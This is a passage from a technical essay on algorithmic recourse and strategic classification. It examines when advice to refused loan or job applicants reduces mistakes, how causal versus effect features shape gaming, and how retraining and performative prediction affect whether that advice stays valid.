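| Circles | Logistic regression | 52 | 36 |
| Census | Logistic regression | 21 | 30 |
| Census | Naive Bayes | 18 | 76 |
| Census | Boosted trees | 15 | 5 |
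| HELOC | Logistic regression | 27 | 40 |
| Credit | Logistic regression | 17 | 5 |

On the synthetic datasets, Moons and Gaussians, the risk rose for all ten models. On the real datasets, each model was combined with three methods of finding advice, making thirty combinations per dataset. The average risk rose in all thirty on HELOC and in 28 on Census, but on Credit it mostly stayed level or fell.

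Nobody in the real data followed any advice, so the data don't record what happened to people afterwards. Fokkema and colleagues set aside most of each data set to train a second model that estimates the chance of success from a person's features, then used its estimates to draw a new outcome for each person whose features had changed. This method assumes compliance from the start. The estimates are also probably least reliable for people who have an unusual combination of features after following the advice. The experiments are good evidence that the theorems still hold when the models are imperfect, but they can't show how real borrowers would respond.

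The exceptions show what has to happen for recourse to reduce mistakes. On Circles, logistic regression has to separate two rings with a straight line, which cuts through both. It refuses almost half of the people who would succeed. The people it refuses then move to the line, much of which runs through the inner ring, where success is likely. Both $q$ and $t$ are high, so approving these people removes more mistakes than it adds.

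Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the exceptions on Census may have occurred because the models were little better than guessing about the people they refused. That cannot be true of the boosted trees. Only 24% of people in the data have high incomes, so approving everyone would give 76 mistakes per hundred, and a model that was wrong about at least half of its refusals would do no better. The boosted trees made 15. They must therefore have refused at least 61 people in a hundred, and for the total to fall to 5 after recourse, more than nine in ten of those refused must have succeeded after moving. The advice evidently made people's chances of success far better than even. One likely reason is that predictions from boosted trees change in jumps, whereas the second theorem assumes a model whose predictions change smoothly. With the other two methods of finding advice, the same model's average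 risk rose to 17 and 35 mistakes per hundred, though these figures varied a great deal between runs.

Naive Bayes made 76 mistakes, as many as the bank would make by approving everybody without giving any advice. Even compliant responses did not help, because the advice led applicants to features that were no better than their old ones.

The Credit result comes more from the decision rule than from recourse. In that data set 93% of people repay, so approving everyone gives 7 mistakes per hundred. Logistic regression made 17, so most of the people it refused would have repaid. Approving everyone without advice would have removed ten of those 17 mistakes, and recourse removed only about two more than that. The model was this strict because its settings gave the few defaulters as much total weight as all the people who repaid. In effect, it refused anyone with less than about a 93% chance of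 repaying. Fokkema and colleagues consider the Credit results too noisy to confirm that the risk fell, although for logistic regression the ranges before and after recourse do not overlap.

### Strict lenders and unequal costs

A lender might well want a rule this strict, even though it does poorly on 0/1 loss. If a false approval costs $k$ times as much as a false refusal, the lender should approve people whose chance of repaying is at least $k/(k+1)$. The cost table in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) sets $k$ at 5, which gives a threshold of 83%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) finds that 82% of Americans at the common credit-score cutoff of 620 do not default on any of their accounts. If a lender breaks even at that cutoff, $k$ is about 4.6. The simulations in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) set $k$ at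 4 and 10, which gives thresholds of 80% and 91%.

The first theorem assumes that people on the boundary have an even chance of repaying, which isn't true for any of these lenders. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and refuses a hundred applicants who each have a 60% chance. They all follow its advice and reach the boundary. The table shows four measures of the result. The last row assumes, as in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

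| Measure | Before | After, compliant | After, defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Mistakes, with false approvals counted four times | 60 | 80 | 160 |
| Bank's profit, in units of one repaid loan | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Average change in an applicant's credit score | 0 | +30 | −15 |

The plain count of mistakes falls, even in the defiant case, but this is a weak answer to Fokkema and colleagues because the count rises in both cases when it uses the bank's own weights. The weighted count rises in general. For each compliant person who moves to the boundary, the weighted loss goes from $q$ to $k(1-t)$. At the boundary $t = k/(k+1)$, so $k(1-t)$ equals $t$, the threshold itself. The average chance of refused people is always below the threshold, so the loss rises. The same condition makes it rise in the defiant case. The first theorem therefore applies to strict lenders too,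 if risk is measured with the weights for which the rule is optimal.

The third row of the table is a more serious problem for the theorem, because the weighted mistakes rise in the compliant case even though the bank hasn't lost any money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains how this kind of discrepancy arises. He criticises the German cost table for charging the bank 1 when it refuses a good customer and nothing when it refuses a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The charge of 1 is a missed opportunity, and Elkan recommends counting benefits from one fixed baseline instead.

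If the applicants stay the same, both ways of counting lead to the same decisions and the difference is harmless, but recourse changes the applicants. A bank with perfect foresight would have earned 60 from the hundred people in the table before they followed the advice and 80 afterwards. The real bank earns nothing from them in either case. The weighted count measures how far the real bank falls short of perfect foresight, and it rises here only because the applicants have improved.

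The same is true of the two overlapping groups. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank gains 43.8 and loses 6.2 per hundred applicants before recourse, for a profit of 37.6. After compliant recourse it gains 68.8 and loses 31.2, so its profit is still 37.6 even though the risk has risen from 0.12 to 0.31. After defiant recourse it gains 50 and loses 50, so it makes no profit.

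Fokkema and colleagues also argue that a default harms the borrower. Whether the average borrower loses depends on how strict the lender is. If a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, borrowers gain on average when their chance of repaying is above two thirds. With compliant recourse, they lose an average of 37.5 points if the boundary is at 50% and gain an average of 30 if it is at 80%. The argument is therefore strongest against lenient lenders, if these assumed numbers are roughly right. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might change if applicants and institutions have different losses, and leave this for later work. They add that counting the effort of following the advice would make recourse look worse.

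### Advice that aims past the boundary

All three theorems about a fixed rule assume that people are advised to do only enough to reach the decision boundary. An institution could recommend larger changes. For the two overlapping groups, compliant recourse would reduce the number of mistakes only if it raised the average chance of repayment among the people who move above 88%. The bank would profit at a much lower chance. If it gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default, raising people to a 70% chance earns it the profit on 40 repaid loans for every hundred people who comply, even though its mistakes about them rise from 12 to 30.

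The bank needs a margin like this if it expects defiant responses. Advice that takes people only to the boundary can't make a profit, because the bank breaks even on those who comply and loses money on everyone else. If four in five people comply, the bank has to aim for about a 60% chance of repayment to cover its losses on the fifth. If only half comply, it has to aim for 88%. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that advice that stops at the boundary can also fail if the bank retrains its model.

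Several existing methods lead people past the decision boundary, usually because they search for realistic combinations of features. Fokkema and colleagues reply that these methods account for how common a combination is, not how often people with it succeed. People with a common combination may still be as likely to fail as to succeed, so if such a method avoids raising the risk, it does so "by luck, but not by design".

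This reply is weaker against some newer methods. In *PAR*, Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) look for features that are typical of accepted people and untypical of denied ones. If "accepted" meant people who went on to repay, these features would indicate a high chance of repayment, but if it only means people whom the model approved, they are just features that the model tends to approve. Sabu and colleagues judge their advice by whether it changes the decision and by how realistic, short and close to the applicant's present features it is. None of these measures shows whether the features are linked to repayment or only to approval.

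The method of Avasarala and colleagues has no boundary. Their model gives each person a score, and the method recommends the action that raises the score most after subtracting the action's cost. Because they assume a linear score and a quadratic cost, the best action is the same for everyone, wherever they start. People therefore all shift by the same amount and do not gather at one point. They may still shift in a direction that improves only the score, so the method also estimates how each action affects the true outcome.

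Other recent work still focuses on the decision. *CERBO* (2026) trains models so that a chosen share of refused people can get approved by making a manageable change, and gives each of them a certificate that the change will reverse the model's decision. *CERBO* warns that the actual outcome may not change. On the Census data, where the model predicts high income, many of the recommended actions reduce a person's working hours, which is unlikely to raise their income.

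### How far the conclusion reaches

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is "not reliably beneficial". They argue that exceptions would not change this conclusion, because a practice should be beneficial nearly all the time before institutions adopt it widely. If "beneficial" means that the rule makes fewer mistakes, they are right when the rule is reasonably accurate and the advice asks for the smallest change needed for acceptance. The exceptions in their experiments came from rules that refused too many good applicants, or from advice that happened to move applicants far past the decision boundary.

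But a rise in mistakes is a poor measure of harm when people comply. By this standard, a training course that turned hopeless job applicants into borderline ones would count as harmful, because employers would find it harder to tell who was suitable. The case against recourse is much stronger when responses are defiant. The bank then lends to people it was right to refuse and loses money on them, and it can prevent this only by making other applicants do pointless work. The theorems do not establish how common such responses are. König and colleagues try to make them rarer by giving advice meant to improve the outcome itself.

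Fokkema's later statements are milder. The plain-language summary says that a counterfactual explanation can give useful insight into a model when nobody needs to act on it. Fokkema's dissertation, *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), says only that following such explanations "can" make a model less accurate. For people who want to act, the original paper suggests looking into ways to contest a decision instead. In the example of the two groups, a successful challenge would help the 6.2 people in a hundred whom the bank wrongly refused, but it would not help the other 43.8, whom the bank was right to refuse and who would have to change before they could repay a loan.

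## Gaming the rule and improving one's case

The theorems of Fokkema and colleagues take people's responses as given, either compliant or defiant. One can often predict which response a piece of advice will produce by checking whether it concerns cause features or effect features.

### Following a change through a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* uses one to describe a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. One arrow runs from a master's degree to programming skill, and another from skill to activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company wants skilled people, but it can see only their degrees and GitHub activity.

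If an applicant completes a degree, her skill rises, and her GitHub activity probably rises too because she now programs more and better. If she instead installs a tool that automatically posts changes to her GitHub account every day, her activity rises but her skill does not, because no causal arrow leads from activity back to skill.

Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention and write it as $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. Setting a feature to a chosen value removes the arrows that lead into it in the causal graph. Once the tool sets the account's activity, the applicant's skill no longer affects it, so the activity is no longer evidence of her skill.

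The automatic posts are a defiant response. The degree is roughly a compliant one, provided that nothing hidden influences both degrees and skill. If ambitious people are more likely both to take degrees and to teach themselves programming, ambition accounts for part of the skill gap between graduates and others. A degree will then help her less than one would expect from the company's records, and her response falls between defiant and compliant.

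### Aiming for approval or for qualification

Counterfactual explanations ignore causal relationships, including those between features. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that this can lead to advice that takes more effort than necessary. They imagine a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches \$225,000. She earns \$75,000 and has saved \$25,000, so her total is \$25,000 short, and the counterfactual explanation is that she would be approved if she saved another \$5,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of \$10,000 would also add \$3,000 to her savings. That would be just enough for approval, and by the paper's measure it takes about half the effort.

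Karimi and colleagues instead propose causal recourse, which selects the action that takes the least effort once its knock-on effects are counted. For 50 refused people in a German credit data set, ordinary counterfactual advice took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. One man would have had to wait six years under the ordinary advice, whereas under causal recourse he would have had to wait one year and borrow \$800 less.

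This is cheaper for applicants, but it still aims only for approval. If automatic posts cost less than a degree, causal recourse recommends the posts. König and colleagues therefore changed the condition that the advice has to meet. Both methods look for the cheapest action $a$ for a person with features $x$, but under different constraints:

$$\text{causal recourse:}\quad P(\hat{Y}=+1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)) \ge r$$

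$$\text{improvement-focused recourse:}\quad P(Y=+1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)) \ge r$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the institution's decision after the action, $Y$ is whether the person is then qualified, and $r$ is a target such as 95%. The first line is a later version of causal recourse that allows for uncertainty, whereas the original required a definite approval. Only actions on the causes of $Y$ can raise the second probability, so improvement-focused recourse never recommends the automatic posts.

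König and colleagues argue that institutions and applicants should both want advice that helps applicants improve their case rather than game the rule. An institution that promises approval to people who follow other advice is making "a binding commitment to misclassification". If it makes no promise, applicants may put in the effort for nothing.

The second constraint doesn't mention approval, but approval usually follows if the rule's scores are accurate. Suppose the institution approves people whose chance of being qualified is above $t$, and someone's advice gives her a chance $\gamma$ of becoming qualified. Her score after acting must then average $\gamma$. It is at most 1 if she is approved and at most $t$ if she is refused, so her chance of approval is at least

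$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1-t}$$

With a target of 95%, this guarantees a 90% chance of approval when the threshold is 50%, but only a 75% chance at a bank with an 80% threshold. Strict lenders would therefore have to recommend larger changes to guarantee the same chance of approval.

Improvement-focused recourse comes in two versions. One predicts the effect of an action on a particular person and requires the exact equations that link the variables. The other predicts the average effect among similar people. It requires only the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and the assumption that no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

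### How many people became qualified

König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice on four simulated data sets, with ten runs of 200 people each. Two of the data sets are abstract. One predicts programming skill from degrees, experience and GitHub records, and one predicts whether hospital visitors are free of Covid. These are the results for the individual versions with a 95% target:

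| Data set | Qualified after counterfactual advice | Qualified after causal recourse | Qualified after improvement-focused recourse | Average cost of the three, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 49% | 95% | 3.1, 2.4, 4.1 |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% | 2.3, 2.2, 3.3 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1.3, 0.1, 11.2 |
| Covid | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0.6, 0.5, 2.0 |

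The original rule approved at least 95% of the people who followed any of this advice. In the programming data, both older methods recommended that everyone polish their GitHub profile, and none of the people the company would have invited had become qualified.

The first row shows that avoiding effect features is not enough. Gaming is impossible there, yet fewer than half of those who followed the older advice became qualified, because that advice took them only to a decision boundary at 50%. A 95% target also reduces the number of mistakes, as long as the rule had wrongly refused more than 5% of these people.

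The experiments favored improvement-focused recourse by giving it the causal model that had generated the data. They also relied on assumptions about effort. In the programming data, one more unit of experience takes as much effort as 50,000 more code changes on GitHub. This makes gaming very attractive, which may be realistic for code changes that can be posted automatically but would not be for a feature that is hard to fake.

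Better advice also cannot rule out gaming, because improvement-focused recourse leaves the rule's reliance on GitHub in place. An applicant who is told to get a degree can still learn about the automatic posts from a friend.

### Rules that encourage useful effort

To close that gap, the institution would have to change the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can lead people to spend their effort usefully. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying homework raises only the homework mark.

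Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, students cheat. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Students then study, although studying is not the fastest way to raise either score.

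No weights would help if studying added only 1 point to each. A student could replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left. In general, the teacher can get students to spend all their time studying if and only if

$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \ge 1$$

where $s_T$ and $s_W$ are the points an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and $c_T$ and $c_W$ are the points an hour of cheating or copying adds. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that the teacher doesn't need a complicated formula. If any grading scheme that rewards higher marks can produce a given mix of effort, a simple weighted sum can produce it too.

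Marks are effect features, since they are signs of what a student has learned. An institution can therefore encourage improvement with effect features alone, as long as real improvement raises several of them at once and faking each one takes separate effort. A company could, for example, combine GitHub activity with a coding test and an interview.

The model assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity raises each mark, and that students keep trying to raise their grade. Someone who needs a loan, by contrast, can stop once she is approved. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who want only a reasonably high probability of passing, and who may not fully understand the rule or the causal graph.

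### Why such rules require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues similarly conclude that a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only an effect feature. In one of their examples, people improve because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. For instance, a programmer might find it easier to contribute to other people's projects if she practises. Whether a rule encourages gaming therefore depends on how difficult these changes are, as well as on whether it uses effect features.

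Miller and colleagues' main result is that an institution can't design a rule that reliably encourages improvement without learning something about causes. Suppose there are only two variables, and a company has a method that takes its past records and the cost of each change, and either finds a rule that makes applicants more skilled or reports that none exists. In the earlier example of open-source contributions, the method finds a rule if contributing builds skill, and reports that none exists if skill only leads people to contribute. Its answer therefore shows which variable causes the other, and the records alone usually can't settle that. They extend the argument to larger causal graphs, where solving a series of such design problems would reveal how all the variables are connected.

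The task may still be feasible, but it is at least as hard as working out causes, which is notoriously difficult to do from past records.

### Accuracy before and after people respond

An institution that does know the causes could drop every effect feature from its rule, but its predictions would be less accurate if those features predict well. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, half are graduates. Of the 50 graduates, 35 are skilled, compared with 15 of the 50 others. Whether or not they have a degree, 90% of skilled people and 10% of unskilled people have active GitHub accounts. The last two columns of the table assume that everyone who is refused does what the rule rewards, and that the degree causes the whole difference in skill between graduates and others.

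| Rule | Mistakes before | Mistakes after | Skilled people after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite people with active accounts | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Invite graduates | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Before people respond to the rules, the GitHub rule makes a third as many mistakes as the degree rule. After they respond, every GitHub account is active, so the company invites everyone, including 50 unskilled people. Under the degree rule, the number of mistakes stays the same, but 20 more people become skilled.

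Not everyone will respond, though. The GitHub rule makes four more mistakes for every tenth of the refused people who fake their activity, so it stays more accurate than the degree rule until half of them do. And if a degree takes too long for most people, the company gives up accuracy for little improvement by switching to the degree rule.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work by Horowitz and Rosenfeld in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. In their summary, a rule based on causes has to cope only with a change in how common each feature is, while other rules also have to cope with gaming. This fits the example, where new degrees change the number of graduates but not the share of graduates who are skilled, which stays at 70%. Fake activity, however, lowers the share of skilled people among those with active accounts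 from 90% to 50%.

Góis and colleagues show that under ideal conditions a rule based only on causes can make no mistakes. Suppose everyone who earns £60,000 or more repays, nobody who earns under £30,000 does, and repayment in between depends on something the bank can't see, such as family wealth. If the bank lends only to people who earn at least £60,000, and applicants are willing and able to raise their income by up to £30,000, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to £60,000 and repays. Those who stay below would have defaulted. If applicants are willing to raise their income by more than the bank expected, some who earned under £30,000 also reach £60,000 and repay.

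The bank succeeds here because it sets its bar where repayment is certain, not where repayment and default are equally likely. Such a point may not exist for real loans, and few people can raise their income by £30,000. The rule is also hard on people who would have repaid on £35,000 and now have to earn far more.

Góis and colleagues get a weaker result when repayment is never certain. It concerns cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that uses only causes misses whatever the other features revealed about the hidden factor. This raises its cross-entropy by a limited amount, at most about 0.69 if the factor has two equally common values. A model that uses all the features keeps some of that information, but its cross-entropy can rise without limit when people change the effect features. The result compares worst cases, so a bank can't use it to tell which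 model will do better with its own applicants.

In their simulations, the more people were willing to do to change their features, the less weight the most accurate rule gave to the non-causal feature, until it ignored that feature entirely. When people did more than the institution had planned for, a rule that used both features lost accuracy, but a rule based only on the causal feature did not. Most of these data came from a simple model with one causal and one non-causal feature, which people could change separately.

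Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, point out that an institution may want accurate predictions, better outcomes, and correct estimates of what causes what, and that one rule may not provide all three. In their example, car insurers often charge drivers less if they have taken a driving course. The course certificate itself prevents no accidents, so an insurer that wanted to estimate causes would give it no weight. An insurer that wanted to predict accidents would ask how much safer certificate holders are, including those who were careful before the course. One that wanted fewer accidents would ask how much the course improves people's driving. Dropping the certificate because it is not a cause would remove a good reason to take the course.

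Choosing between features that cause the predicted outcome and features that are effects of it partly determines which actions people will take. Using an effect is dangerous when people can change it directly with little effort, and much less so when the easiest way to change it is to improve the outcome itself.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

The main objection to all these methods is that institutions rarely have a causal graph. König and colleagues accept this and add that it is hard to test whether hidden factors influence several variables at once. Researchers often draw the graph themselves, as Karimi and colleagues did for the German credit data and Avasarala and colleagues did for Taiwanese credit-card records. Both groups then used regression to estimate the strength of each arrow, but regression produces an estimate even if the arrow points the wrong way.

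Mistakes in the causal graph can waste much of applicants' effort. In König and colleagues' programming data, following improvement-focused advice took about a hundred times as much effort as following causal recourse. That effort makes people better qualified if the graph is right, but if degrees don't build skill, they spend years on something no more useful than the automatic posts.

One reply is that advice given without a causal graph also rests on causal assumptions. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation generally leads to the predicted result only if those features influence no others. A bank that gives such advice is in effect assuming a graph with no arrows between features, which is almost certainly wrong. This is a good argument against treating counterfactual explanations as neutral, but the bank still doesn't know which graph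 is right.

More practically, institutions can learn about causes by watching how people respond. Shavit and colleagues propose that an insurer test several rules at once, each rewarding a single feature and applied to a different group of customers, and compare the groups' later accidents. If rewarding the driving course leads to fewer accidents, the insurer should give the course more weight, even without knowing why it works. This avoids the difficulty that Miller and colleagues identified, because the insurer runs an experiment instead of relying on past records.

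Gaming can also provide the information. According to Shavit and colleagues, *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that an institution that repeatedly fits a linear regression to fresh data will eventually find the true effect of each feature. Suppose a company starts by rewarding GitHub activity. Applicants inflate their activity without becoming more skilled, so the next regression gives it less weight because it no longer predicts skill. A feature that builds skill keeps its weight when applicants change it.

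*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses changes in the rule more directly. When an institution changes its rule, people change their features, and if the new rule affects outcomes in no other way, any change in outcomes must come from those features. The paper notes that this approach does not work in the model of Shavit and colleagues, where a new rule can also lead people to change things the institution doesn't see.

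These methods assume simple linear relationships, and the institution has to make mistakes to learn. Shavit and colleagues also assume that the institution sees everyone's outcome. An insurer sees its customers' accidents, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Recourse reduces this last problem, because people who successfully follow the advice get loans, and the bank then finds out whether they repay. The bank could recommend different changes to similar applicants at random and compare how many in each group default. This trial would show which advice makes people more likely to repay, though it would not produce a full causal graph. The bank would have to accept more defaults, and some applicants would put their effort into the less useful advice.

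## What happens when the model is retrained

A bank that runs such a trial will want to use what it learns, and most lenders periodically refit their models to recent data. Some of the new data will describe people who changed their features because of the old model. The shortage of places that Jabbari studies only makes a bank raise its approval threshold, whereas retraining changes the scores themselves. The changes an applicant made on the bank's exact advice may therefore no longer count in her favour.

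### Predictions that change what they predict

If a bank considers a customer risky and charges her a high interest rate, the rate itself makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this example and call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome that it predicts. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that arise when an institution uses a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk of the model is its expected loss on those data:

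$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A bank can rarely find it directly, because it doesn't know how customers would respond to a model it has never used. It can, however, keep retraining, which means choosing the model that best fits the data from the previous round:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\left[\ell(Z;\varphi)\right]$$

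If this step returns the model that the bank already uses, the model is performatively stable.

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for all its borrowers and sets its interest rate based on that prediction. If it predicted no defaults, 10% of borrowers would default, and each percentage point it adds to the prediction raises the actual default rate by half a point. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, which here is 10 plus half the current prediction. A bank that starts by predicting 10% sees 15% default, so it retrains to predict 15% and sees 17.5%. Each retraining halves the gap to 20%. At 20% the prediction is exactly right, but half of those defaults happen only because the bank predicted them.

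Retraining doesn't always settle. The effect can be negative, for instance if the bank helps customers whom it expects to default, and it can be stronger:

| Change in the true rate per predicted point | First four predictions | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |
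| +1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Rises until everyone defaults |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for models with many parameters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters, $\gamma$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

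$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the loan example $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is that a predicted point changes the true rate by less than one point. Beyond the limit, retraining can fail, as it does for −1 and +1.5.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that an institution can make retraining settle even under strong feedback if it penalises large predictions. With a suitable penalty, the bank in the last row would halve each new prediction and settle at a predicted default rate of 20%, but 40% of its borrowers would then default. The penalised model still ranks people correctly by the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, provided the feedback is equally strong for everyone. That ranking is enough for a lender who funds the best-ranked applicants,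 but a lender who approves everybody above an 80% chance of repayment also needs accurate probabilities.

### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model need not be the best one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event has a chance of $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The true chance is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so bolder predictions make the event easier to predict. Under squared loss, the stable and the optimal parameters are

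$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for people with $X=1$, which is their true chance. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true chance under that model is only 77%. Its average loss is still lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push people towards the predicted outcome. An institution can thus reduce its errors by making people more predictable, which isn't obviously good for them.

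In Frankel and Kartik's credit score example, likewise, a weight of 0.68 is stable and a weight of 0.59 is optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data change little in response to the model and the loss function is strongly curved. Without such conditions they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stability is still the more practical aim, because an institution can reach it by retraining alone and can check it more easily.

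Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that outcomes also jump like this in practice. Schools often give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Recourse can probably cause similar jumps, since an institution gives advice only to people below its cutoff, and many of them then end up at the same point.

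Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the institution choose at random among its successive models. If it retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch, its predictions in the example are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and eventually approach ½. The resulting mixture of models is approximately stable however people respond. The drawback for recourse is that two applicants with the same features could get different decisions, and advice would have to work under every model in the mixture.

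### When advice survives retraining

An applicant cares less about whether the model stops changing than about whether it still approves her. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* therefore studies an institution that gives advice, waits for refused applicants to follow it, and then fits the best possible model to a mixture of old and new data, keeping the same threshold. The advice is performatively valid if the new model approves all the feature values that the old one approved, whatever the share of new data. Advice based on a stable model is always valid, but advice can also be valid when the model changes.

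For feature values that the old model approved, the best prediction stays the same if and only if, among people who now have those values, knowing who followed advice to get there doesn't help predict who is qualified. A compliant response meets this condition by definition. Under a defiant response, people who followed the advice are less likely to be qualified than others with the same features, so the best prediction changes.

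Advice that takes people only as far as the decision boundary leaves no margin for newcomers who are less likely to be qualified than the people already there. If people at the boundary have a 50% chance of being qualified, and some newcomers have only a 20% chance, the average drops below 50% and the best model refuses everyone there. If the advice instead takes people to a point where the usual chance is 70%, these newcomers can make up 40% of the people there before the average falls to 50%. A very small drop would not show up in a real model fitted to limited data, so a few defiant responses might do no harm in practice.

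If no hidden factor influences several variables at once, advice can become invalid only when it tells people to change an effect feature or when the institution used an effect feature to decide whom to refuse or what to recommend.

In the paper's example of advice to change an effect feature, a closed psychiatric facility lets patients out for a day if they are unlikely to harm themselves. It adds a long-term score to one from a short examination of the patient's mood that day, where higher scores mean less risk, and approves patients whose total is zero or more. A patient with a long-term score of −1 can reach zero by learning which answers earn +1 in the examination. Other patients with these two scores have a 50% chance of being safe. But her rehearsed answers give no information about her mood, so her chance is only 16%, the same as for any patient with a long-term score of −1 whose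 mood is unknown.

When the facility retrains the model, it gives less weight to the examination and again refuses every patient who rehearsed and has a negative long-term score. The advice still works for a patient with a long-term score of +1 who failed because of one bad examination. Her chance of being safe is 84%, so the facility can keep approving patients like her.

### A degree that stops counting

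Advice can fail even if it recommends changing only a cause of being qualified. The paper's example is the company that screens software engineers by degrees and GitHub activity. Applicants also differ in autonomy, which the company can't see and which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and graduates are qualified if theirs is above 0.45. All graduates are active on GitHub, but among other applicants only the qualified ones are.

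Therefore, 55 of 100 graduates are qualified, compared with 45 of 100 applicants without a degree. A company that requires a 50% chance of being qualified invites all the graduates and the 45 active non-graduates. It refuses the other 55 and advises them to get a degree. A degree does make people more likely to be qualified, but all 55 have an autonomy below 0.55, so it would qualify only the ten who are above 0.45.

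Suppose that 25 of the 55 follow the advice, so that they make up 20% of all graduates. The share of graduates who are qualified falls from 55% to about 48%, and the retrained model refuses every graduate, including the 100 who never needed advice. Sixteen new graduates would have been enough to cause this. If all 55 get a degree, the numbers are as follows:

| Per 200 applicants | Before | After the degrees, old rule | After the degrees, retrained rule |
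|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 145 | 200 | 45 |
| Qualified | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| False approvals | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| False refusals | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| All mistakes | 45 | 90 | 65 |

The company has a good reason to retrain, because retraining cuts its mistakes from 90 to 65. But it hurts 65 qualified graduates, 55 of whom had their degrees from the start.

The trouble comes from GitHub activity, although nobody was advised to change it. Inactivity showed that the refused applicants had low autonomy, and once they have a degree and become active, the company can no longer tell them apart from other graduates. A rule based only on degrees would avoid this. The company would refuse all 100 non-graduates, and if they all got a degree, 55 of them would be qualified, the same share as among existing graduates. But this rule would produce 90 mistakes before anyone responded, twice as many as the original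 rule.

The company could also limit its advice to actions that give a person a 95% chance of becoming qualified, as König and colleagues propose. It would then not suggest a degree that works for only 18% of the people who get one. The example shows that changing a cause is not enough to keep advice valid, but it is weaker evidence against advice that makes most people qualified.

### Unmeasured causes that last

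The paper gives two assumptions under which advice about causes is always valid. One is that the unmeasured influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh between the first decision and the second, so an earlier refusal gives no information about those influences at the second. This might be roughly true of the psychiatric facility, where the weather and the choice of examination questions change daily.

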